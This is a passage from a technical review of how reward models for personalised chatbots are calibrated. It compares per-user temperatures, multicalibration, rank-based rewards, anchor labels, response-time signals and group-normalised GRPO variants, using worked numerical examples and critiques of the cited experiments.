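| MovieLens 10M | 0.128 | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |
| CiteULike | 0.048 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |
| MovieLens 25M | 0.157 | 0.042 | 0.0098 |
| Amazon Books | 0.337 | 0.058 | 0.017 |

The shared map removed 73–96% of the error, and separate maps removed 71–82% of what was left. However, a low ECE is easy to get when nearly all outcomes are negative. If a user has four test interactions among 2,000 items, predicting 0% for every item gives an ECE of 0.002.

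The effect on recommendations is a better sign that the separate maps helped. PerK uses the probabilities to decide how many items to show each user. It then scores each list by dividing the number of relevant items in it by the list's length or the number of relevant items available, whichever is smaller. On MovieLens 25M, this score averaged 0.40 with the shared map and 0.47 with separate maps. Separate maps also raised it on the other three datasets.

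PerK had far more data per user than a reward model would. Every user had at least 20 interactions, and PerK used a fifth of them, sometimes as few as four, to fit the map. It also counted every item the user hadn't interacted with as a negative example, which added thousands of cases. A chatbot user who chooses between two responses gives no information about responses the chatbot didn't show.

Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, a dissertation that includes PerK, also proposes more flexible maps. Platt scaling is exactly right if the scores of liked items and those of other items follow normal distributions with the same variance. But users like few items, and these tend to resemble each other, so the two variances usually differ. Allowing for this adds a squared term, which gives Gaussian calibration:

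P = σ( a s² + b s + c )

Gamma calibration, which suits skewed distributions, shifts all scores to be positive and then replaces s² with the logarithm of s. Both methods restrict a and b so that a higher score always means a higher probability.

Kweon tested the maps on songs and coats, using test sets in which people had rated randomly chosen items. All users shared one map. For each of ten combinations of dataset and recommender, the better of the two new maps had an ECE 5–26% lower than that of the best existing method. Kweon also gave more weight to interactions with items that few people see, since people may ignore an item only because they never saw it. This weighting lowered the ECE of every smooth map, by 7–77%.

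Gaussian calibration has no advantage over temperature scaling on preference pairs. Reversing a pair changes the sign of the gap but not of its square, so the probabilities of the two orders add up to 100% for every gap only if a and c are zero, which reduces the method to temperature scaling. The terms with a and c could help only if users rate single responses, as PRISM participants do.

### Models that learn how consistent each annotator is

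A model can also estimate how consistent people are while it learns the reward. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) give every annotator u a positive consistency parameter γ_u:

P(u prefers i to j) = F( γ_u (s_i − s_j) )

Here s_i is the score of item i, F can be the logistic function, and γ is the inverse of a per-user temperature. Because doubling every γ and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, the method fixes the average γ at 1. It then updates the scores and the γ values in small alternating steps until both converge. Xie and colleagues prove that if annotators differ in consistency, this method gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming they are equally consistent, because it gives careless annotators less weight.

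The second step in Xie and colleagues' method adjusts another model's scores as little as possible to match the annotators' consensus ranking. If the consensus ranks three items from worst to best and the model scores them 3, 5 and 4, the adjusted scores are 3, 4.5 and 4.5. They call this calibration but note that it differs from matching predictions to frequencies. They designed the method for tasks such as judging how hard a courier's route is, where they attribute disagreement to differences in expertise.

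Fitting one parameter per annotator still requires several choices from each. Liu and colleagues, whose personal multipliers appeared earlier, instead predict the multiplier from a person's traits, so a newcomer who fills in a questionnaire gets one before making any choices. They used 42,306 pairs from PRISM, built from participants' ratings of the first responses in each conversation. The traits included age, education, religion, location and familiarity with language models. The training loss is convex in the reward parameters if the multipliers are fixed, and in the multiplier's parameters if the rewards are fixed, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between updating the two.

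Other traits being equal, participants aged 55–64 had a multiplier 0.28 higher than the youngest group's, and those somewhat familiar with language models had a multiplier 0.20 higher than the reference group's. Fluency in English added only 0.009. If the reference multiplier is 1, a difference of 0.28 raises a prediction of 75% to 80%.

The confidence intervals around these effects, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest group listed, are probably too narrow. The calculation treats all pairs as independent, but each participant supplied about 28 pairs on average, and many pairs share a rating. Even a real average effect may explain little of the variation between people, as Raj found when comparing demographic groups.

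Liu and colleagues mainly use the multipliers to estimate one shared reward and its uncertainty. They use this estimate to compare language models and select responses, but don't check whether predictions are calibrated for each participant. Such a check would have to keep the multiplier in the prediction.

### Correcting one group after another

Using a temperature or multiplier assumes that a user's probabilities are off by the same factor on every pair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a procedure for multicalibration that doesn't need this assumption. It finds a group of cases with similar predictions whose outcomes differ from those predictions on average, shifts the predictions to match, and repeats until no large differences remain.

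The procedure starts with a prediction of 75% for both firm and mild users. Firm users choose A 95% of the time, so it raises their predictions by 20 points, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1675. Lowering the mild users' predictions by 20 points then brings the score to 0.1475. Every correction reduces the squared error, so the procedure must eventually stop. It can also correct predictions for a minority that ranks the responses in the opposite order, for example by moving a prediction from 66% to 10%. But the same shift would apply to all of the minority's pairs with a prediction of 66%, unless the groups are also defined by features of the responses.

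In the original procedure, someone has to list the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with features such as age and country. An algorithm builds a series of small decision trees that use these features and the model's current prediction to find where the model is wrong. Correcting one region changes which cases have similar predictions, so the algorithm repeats the process with the new predictions. It stops when the log loss on held-out data no longer improves, and leaves the original model unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

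Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of its machine-learning models. In live experiments on 27 of these models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. In another group of more than 120 models, it reduced ECE for 86% and log loss for 89%. These results are strong evidence that group corrections work at scale, but they don't come from reward models for chatbots.

Applying the method to individual chatbot users would be difficult because it needs many choices per group. Detecting a 5-point error in predictions of 75% takes 300 comparisons if the error must be twice the standard error. With 22 pairs per user, the median in Ryan and colleagues' PRISM benchmark, each group would need at least 14 users, or about 140 if their pairs are spread over ten levels of prediction. It might help to group users by how often their earlier choices agreed with the higher-scored response, since this would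 tend to separate users with firm preferences from those with mild ones.

### Scores as ranks within a prompt

Another way to give scores a fixed zero and unit is to replace each one with a rank. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, sample K responses to a prompt from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The new score of a response y is the share of these that it beats:

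C(x, y) = (1/K) Σ w(y, z_i)

Here w is 1 if y scores higher than the sampled response z_i, 0 if it scores lower, and 0.5 if they tie. A rescaled score of 0.5 means the response is about as good as the reference model's median response to that prompt. The researchers used 100 samples per prompt, which gives a 95% probability that the measured share is within about 14 percentage points of the true share for every response.

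They call this reward calibration, but the result, C, is a rank rather than a preference probability. Multiplying all scores by 10, or applying any other transformation that keeps their order, leaves C unchanged. If all the responses to a prompt score within 0.02 of each other, people are nearly indifferent and choose the best one over any other at most 50.5% of the time, yet its rank is still close to 1. A user with strong preferences and a user with mild ones also produce identical ranks if they order the responses the same way.

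Balashankar and colleagues argue that reward models are typically miscalibrated. As evidence, they plot the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks, and the points stray from a straight line. This shows only that the scores aren't evenly spread. A reward model with perfectly accurate preference probabilities could produce the same plot.

The ranks are meant for training a policy. For systems that pick the best of several responses, the researchers transform the ranks further so that training rewards the highest ones most. The resulting policies won up to 3% more best-of-four comparisons on helpfulness, and up to 8% more on summaries, than the best existing method. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and its choices matched people's on 76–78% of pairs. The experiments did not distinguish between users.

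### Fixing the unit with two anchors

If a model gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, preference pairs can't fix the unit of its scores, because doubling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change its predictions. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying them all by any other positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, doesn't change the predictions either. The size of a learned standard deviation therefore has no meaning on its own, however many pairs the model is trained on.

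Their solution is to add information about single responses. They set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and label each response according to whether its value is above each one, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response's value exceeds the lower and upper thresholds, its standard deviation s and mean μ are

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), μ = τ₁ + s z₁

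where z₁ and z₂ are the values that the normal cumulative distribution function turns into q₁ and q₂.

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the upper one has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A more divisive response might have chances of 69% and 31%, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Comparing the two responses with each other would show only a 50% split. One threshold wouldn't be enough either, because both responses would exceed a threshold of 0 half the time.

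The model trains on the preference pairs and the threshold labels together. Fang and colleagues prove an error bound that depends mainly on the size of the smaller dataset, so having many pairs can't make up for having few labels. In their experiments, training with half of the labels gave almost the same accuracy on RewardBench as training with all of them.

Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing reward model or with language models acting as judges. The table compares an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a mean-and-variance model without anchors, and one with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three learned from soft labels and have 3 billion parameters.

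| Training data and test | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, no anchors | Accuracy, anchors | Brier score, Bradley–Terry | Brier score, no anchors | Brier score, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.167 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% | 0.236 | 0.242 | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.141 |
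| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.246 |

Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench, where each pair has one correct answer, but much less on PPE-P, which consists of people's choices. On PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref did slightly better than the one with anchors. None of the other models received the judge's labels, so the gains may come from the information about quality in a strong judge's labels rather than from fixing the unit. A fairer comparison would give a Bradley–Terry model the same labels.

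It is also unclear whose uncertainty the standard deviation measures. The judge gives each response one label, so the model partly learns how hard that label is to predict from the text, which isn't the same as how much people disagree. Users could supply the labels instead, which would show how they differ. But they may apply the labels differently, so the thresholds would also need calibrating for each user.

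### Learning strength from response times and agreement

Preference pairs also don't record how strong each preference was. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, and Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use signals such as this. A choice made in two seconds may be quick for one annotator and slow for another, so the method compares times only within a group of similar choices, such as those of one annotator.

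Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then applies the Plackett–Luce model to the score gaps, each measured as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, and the reward model's gaps for them are 2 and 1. The probability of the observed order is

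e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49

If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The imaginary comparison pushes both gaps above zero, so the chosen response scores higher. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned preference strength. It is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences in value between items, ignoring which item is better. A value of 1 means that the predicted sizes are an increasing linear function of the true ones. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't change the correlation, so a model with a perfect correlation can still be badly miscalibrated. The ResponseRank loss doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities either, because it fits the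 order of response times as well as the choices. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities would still have to fit a temperature afterwards.

The correlation can be computed only in simulations, where the true values are known. The simulated response times were shorter for some annotators than for others. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank clearly worse, so the gain came from the times and not just from the form of the loss.

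Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has judgements from 227 crowdworkers, and tried three signals of preference strength. Real response times, compared within each annotator, gave poor results. The researchers suggest that this is because annotators spent much of the recorded time explaining their choices and filling in other fields. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the Bradley–Terry model's result with about 30% fewer pairs.

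However, agreement among annotators doesn't show how strongly each one feels. Four people may all prefer the same response only slightly, and one person may feel strongly about a pair that divides the others. Two of the signals could show how firm a particular annotator's preferences are, but they brought no clear benefit on real data. The researchers measured that benefit by ranking accuracy on a benchmark with correct answers, not by how well the model predicted each annotator's choices.

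## When the size of a score matters and when its order is enough

If a system compares one user's scores for a single prompt only with each other, their order is enough. The size of a score matters when the system weighs it against something else, such as a training penalty, another user's score or the burden of asking the user a question.

| Use | What the system weighs | What the scores must get right |
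|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses for one user | The scores themselves | Order |
| Training a policy with a penalty for leaving its starting model | Score gap against the penalty | Size of each gap |
| Steering a language model as it writes | Score gap against the model's own probabilities | Size of each gap |
| Choosing one response for several users | One user's scores against another's | A common unit for all users |
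| Asking, abstaining or showing alternatives | Predicted preference against a threshold | Calibrated probabilities |

### Picking the best response for one user

The pooled reward model scores A higher than B for both firm and mild users. A system that shows each user the higher-scoring response therefore shows everyone A, which they all prefer, and rescaling the scores wouldn't change that. A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the higher-scoring response has no reason to recalibrate it or add a per-user temperature.

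Poddar and colleagues, who developed VPL, relied only on the order of the scores in a simulated household task. A robot had to put a bowl in one of five places, and it chose the place with the highest predicted reward for the user. The researchers rescaled rewards in tasks that took many steps, but not in this one.

The order must be the user's own, and size can matter again if the system isn't sure what kind of user it has. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new user mildly prefers A and would choose it 55% of the time, and a 30% chance that the user firmly prefers B and would choose A only 5% of the time. Although the user probably prefers A, the overall chance that they choose it is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 40%, so B is the better pick. Calculating this requires knowing how strong each kind of user's preference is.

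### Training a policy against a penalty

When developers train a policy with a penalty for moving away from its starting model, the policy should make this quantity as large as possible for a given prompt x:

Σ π(y) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

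To derive the formula used earlier for a trained policy's odds, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability ε from response b to response a. The average score changes by ε times the score gap. The penalty changes by

ε β [ log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) − log( π(b) / π₀(b) ) ]

At the optimum, no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal. Dividing by ε β and rearranging gives

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × e^(gap/β)

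Training thus multiplies the starting odds of the two responses by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, the factor is 19 for a firm user's gap of 2.94, 3 for the pooled gap of 1.10, and 1.2 for a mild user's gap of 0.20. The table shows how often the best policy writes A if the starting model writes A and B equally often.

| Penalty strength β | Firm user's gap | Pooled gap | Mild user's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
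| 10 | 57% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.998% | 88% |

At β = 1, the pooled gap pushes the policy toward A too weakly for firm users and too hard for mild ones. Pushing too hard can do harm even though everyone in this example prefers A. The starting model has qualities that the reward model doesn't measure, and a mild user gains too little from A to justify moving so far from the starting model.

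Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Developers who try several values of β and keep the one with the best results therefore correct any scale error that all users share, perhaps without knowing it. But a single β can't suit both kinds of user. With the pooled gap, firm users would need a β of 0.37 and mild users a β of 5.5, the same values as their temperatures.

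When users rank responses differently, weakening the penalty hurts the minority. With the pooled gap of 0.66 from the earlier example, the best shared policy produces A 66% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1, including for the 30% of users who want B.

Reward-guided decoding makes a similar trade without further training of the language model. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, study it as a way to personalise a chatbot, since training a separate policy for each user would cost too much. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens (words or parts of words), adds λ times the reward model's score to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the language model considers token b seven times as probable as token a, a difference of 1.95 in log-probability.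 With λ = 1, a reward-score gap of 2.94 in favour of a puts a ahead, but a gap of 1.10 leaves b ahead.

### Asking, abstaining and showing alternatives

A system that is unsure what a user wants can ask, show two responses or decline to answer. These options all have drawbacks, so the system needs a threshold for when to use them. Suppose giving someone the response they like less causes 1 unit of annoyance, and asking first causes 0.3. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 30%.

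The pooled model is perfectly calibrated across all users, but it predicts that everyone has a 25% chance of preferring B, so the system never asks when a question carries a loss of 0.30. This is right for firm users, who want B only 5% of the time, but wrong for mild users, who want it 45% of the time and lose an average of 0.45 per guess. If a question carried a loss of only 0.10, the system would always ask, which would be wrong for firm users because their expected loss from a guess is only 0.05.

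Even calibration for each user doesn't fully settle when to ask a question, because the calculation assumes that all wrong guesses are equally bad. Two users might each choose A 55% of the time, one because they hardly care and the other because they care a great deal but want different things on different days. Only the second would want the question, which may annoy the first more than a wrong response would. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about a user, but this would also treat both users alike.

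### How users end up on different scales

A user-conditioned reward model can put users on different scales for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards VPL learned for different users varied vastly in scale. To explain this, they give an example of two reward functions that fit the same choices equally well. One assigns two states rewards of 100 and 50, and the other assigns them 50 and 0. But the gap is 50 in both cases, so the example changes only the zero point of the reward rather than its scale.

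A more likely cause is that some of the simulated users were perfectly consistent. In a maze task, for example, users always preferred the position closer to their goal. When someone always makes the same choice, the loss is tiny whether the model learns a score gap of 5, which gives that choice a probability of 99.3%, or a gap of 50, which gives it practically 100%. The size of the learned gap therefore depends mostly on details such as when training stopped.

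When one policy learns to serve many users whose rewards are on different scales, users with larger rewards can have more influence on each update. To correct this, the researchers replace each raw reward with the average predicted probability that the user would prefer the state being scored to each of 1,000 others from the data. The new rewards lie between 0 and 1 for every user and amount to a predicted Borda count for that user.

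This removes arbitrary differences in scale but keeps much of the difference between firm and mild users. Suppose the comparison set contains only A and B, and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. A's new reward is then 0.45 higher than B's for a firm user and 0.05 higher for a mild one. For two users with raw gaps of 5 and 50, the new gaps are 0.49 and 0.50. These rewards are only right if the probabilities are, so calibration here directly affects what the policy learns.

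In the maze, policies trained on these win probabilities reached the user's goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards. They also did better than policies trained on rewards divided by the largest reward for any user, although the two methods were about equal in a robot-arm task. Dividing by the average reward failed badly, which is unsurprising if the zero point is arbitrary, because the average can then be close to zero or negative. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues did not train policies and measured only how accurately the reward models ranked responses.

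### Normalising within groups of users

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, removes the scale of rewards altogether. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and the algorithm turns each response's reward R into an advantage:

advantage = (R − mean of these responses' rewards) / their standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With only two responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the score gap is 2.94 or 0.20. The formula for the best policy therefore doesn't apply to the raw gaps, and a mild preference has as much effect on the policy update as a strong one.

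Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep the formula but change the mean and standard deviation. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into groups with similar preferences and calculates both statistics from all rewards recorded so far for the user's group. Suppose a group's rewards have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two responses with rewards of 0.5 and 0.3 get advantages of +1 and 0, while two with rewards of 0.31 and 0.29 get +0.05 and −0.05. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. P-GRPO lets large reward differences count for more than small ones within a group, while putting all groups on a common scale.

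Wang and colleagues' argument that P-GRPO corrects an imbalance in GRPO is weaker than it looks. They consider three groups of users whose responses pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage is 0.6 for the first two groups and 1.0 for the third, so the third has more influence on training. But if every prompt in a group has the same pass rate, the group's mean and standard deviation equal those of each prompt, and P-GRPO gives the same three averages. GRPO also compares only responses written for the same user, so it already removes differences in scale between users.

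In the main experiment, a language model with 8 billion parameters predicted which of several films a person watched next. The researchers grouped people by age, gender and occupation.

| Training method | Accuracy | Difference between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, ten groups | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, everyone in one group | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
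| P-GRPO, ten random groups | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |

Most of the gain disappeared with random groups, so it matters which users share statistics. However, a single group and ten random groups should give nearly the same result, and they differ by a point, which gives some idea of the noise. The paper's text reports lower accuracies for what appears to be the same comparison, 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for P-GRPO. With 50 groups, accuracy was 74.1% and the difference between groups rose to 26.9 points, probably because the smallest groups supplied too few rewards. Giving each user their own statistics could make this worse.

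PARPO, the method in *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless keeps a running mean and variance for each user. It trains agents that use tools to carry out tasks. It calculates one advantage for general quality, as GRPO does, and another for how well the result suits the user, then adds them with fixed weights. A language model judged the results on a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. The full system scored 0.771, compared with 0.725 without the per-user statistics and 0.723 with plain GRPO.

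The two experiments provide little evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs. Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers in some tasks and similarity to a reference text in others. PARPO used a learned preference score, but removing it lowered the judge's rating only from 0.771 to 0.760.

### A correction or a choice about whose preferences count

Equalising scales corrects an error if the differences are accidents of training, like the gaps of 5 and 50, but loses information if they reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. The effect also depends on whether users share a response. A policy that receives information about the user can learn to write A for one person and B for another, so equalising mainly changes how far it moves from the starting model for each. When everyone gets the same response, equalising can change whose preference that response follows.

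Suppose one user strongly prefers A and ten mildly prefer B. The table compares three ways of choosing a single response for all eleven.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the raw score gaps | A wins, by 2.94 to 2.01 |
| Average the preference probabilities | B wins, with 50.5% |
| Give every user's gap the same size | B wins, by 10 to 1 |

Every user's order is the same under all three rules. The first gives most weight to firmness, and the last gives everyone one vote.

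If a model predicts a 99% chance that someone will pick A, but they pick it 55% of the time, we can shrink that person's score gap and check the correction against further choices. But no number of choices can show that a gap of 2.94 should outweigh ten gaps of 0.20, because we can't tell from choices whether the user with the larger gap cares more or just chooses more carefully.

Wang and colleagues present equal influence for each group as a matter of fairness, and say that a moderate reward for a preference that is hard to satisfy should count as much as a high reward for an easy one. That is defensible, but it is a view about whose preferences count, not a fact about the rewards. They also recommend that users be able to see and change their group and opt out of personalisation, and that developers report results separately for each group.

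### Does ranking accuracy predict what users get?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward model produces better responses, as it should if only the order of scores mattered. They used reward-guided decoding and a dataset they built from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair, the chosen title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The language model writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores its word overlap with the author's real title from 0 to 100. The results below are for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

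| Method | Ranking accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.07 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.82 |
| No reward model | – | 45.46 |
| Prompt with eight of the user's earlier choices | – | 48.90 |

A gap of nearly 20 points in ranking accuracy made no difference to the titles. With language models of 3 billion parameters or more, the best method put earlier choices on similar abstracts into the prompt and used no reward model. With the two smaller models, the best reward-guided methods did about 1.5 points better than this method.

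The result for PReF suggests that the score gaps may have been too small, compared with the differences in log-probability, to change many words. Its rankings were little better than chance, so its reward model should have damaged the titles if it had much influence on them. Ranking accuracy can't detect this problem because it measures only the order of the scores. Another possible explanation is that the method applies scores to unfinished text, while most of the reward models learned from complete responses.

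The dataset may also contain little information about personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often pick the right title by how well it fits the abstract. This would explain why the shared model reached 85% without any information about the author.

The same experiments show why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate the outputs it guided. The shared model scored guided titles above unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, although the guided titles' ROUGE-1 was only 0.5 points higher. A system that searches for high scores can find responses that the reward model scores too highly, so calibration on recorded pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on the responses users will see.

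In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared reward models' ranking accuracy with their results in two other uses. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with one response that meets the user's stated needs and one that is good in general but ignores those needs. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and to train that model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model judged whether the responses met the user's needs.

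The correlation between the reward models' rankings by accuracy and by results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would mean the same order. Ma and colleagues stress that this is better than the correlation for an earlier personalised benchmark. But with only six models, a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. One model, InternLM2-1.8B, also lowers both correlations considerably, because it was the least accurate at 54% but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

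Miscalibration can't explain the weak correlation for best-of-16, because that method uses only the order of scores. A likelier reason is that a much stronger model wrote the benchmark's pairs, so they differ from the 16 responses the reward models had to rank. To be useful, the order must be accurate for the responses the system actually compares. The PPO result is also weak evidence about calibration, because Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so the score gaps weren't weighed against anything.

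Neither study measured calibration, so neither shows that calibration would predict behaviour better than ranking accuracy does. Zeng and colleagues found that reward models with a lower ECE produced better policies, but their training method also used only the order of scores. To test this directly, researchers could change the size of the gaps between scores while keeping each user's ranking fixed, train policies on both versions with the same penalty, and ask the same users which policy's responses they prefer.
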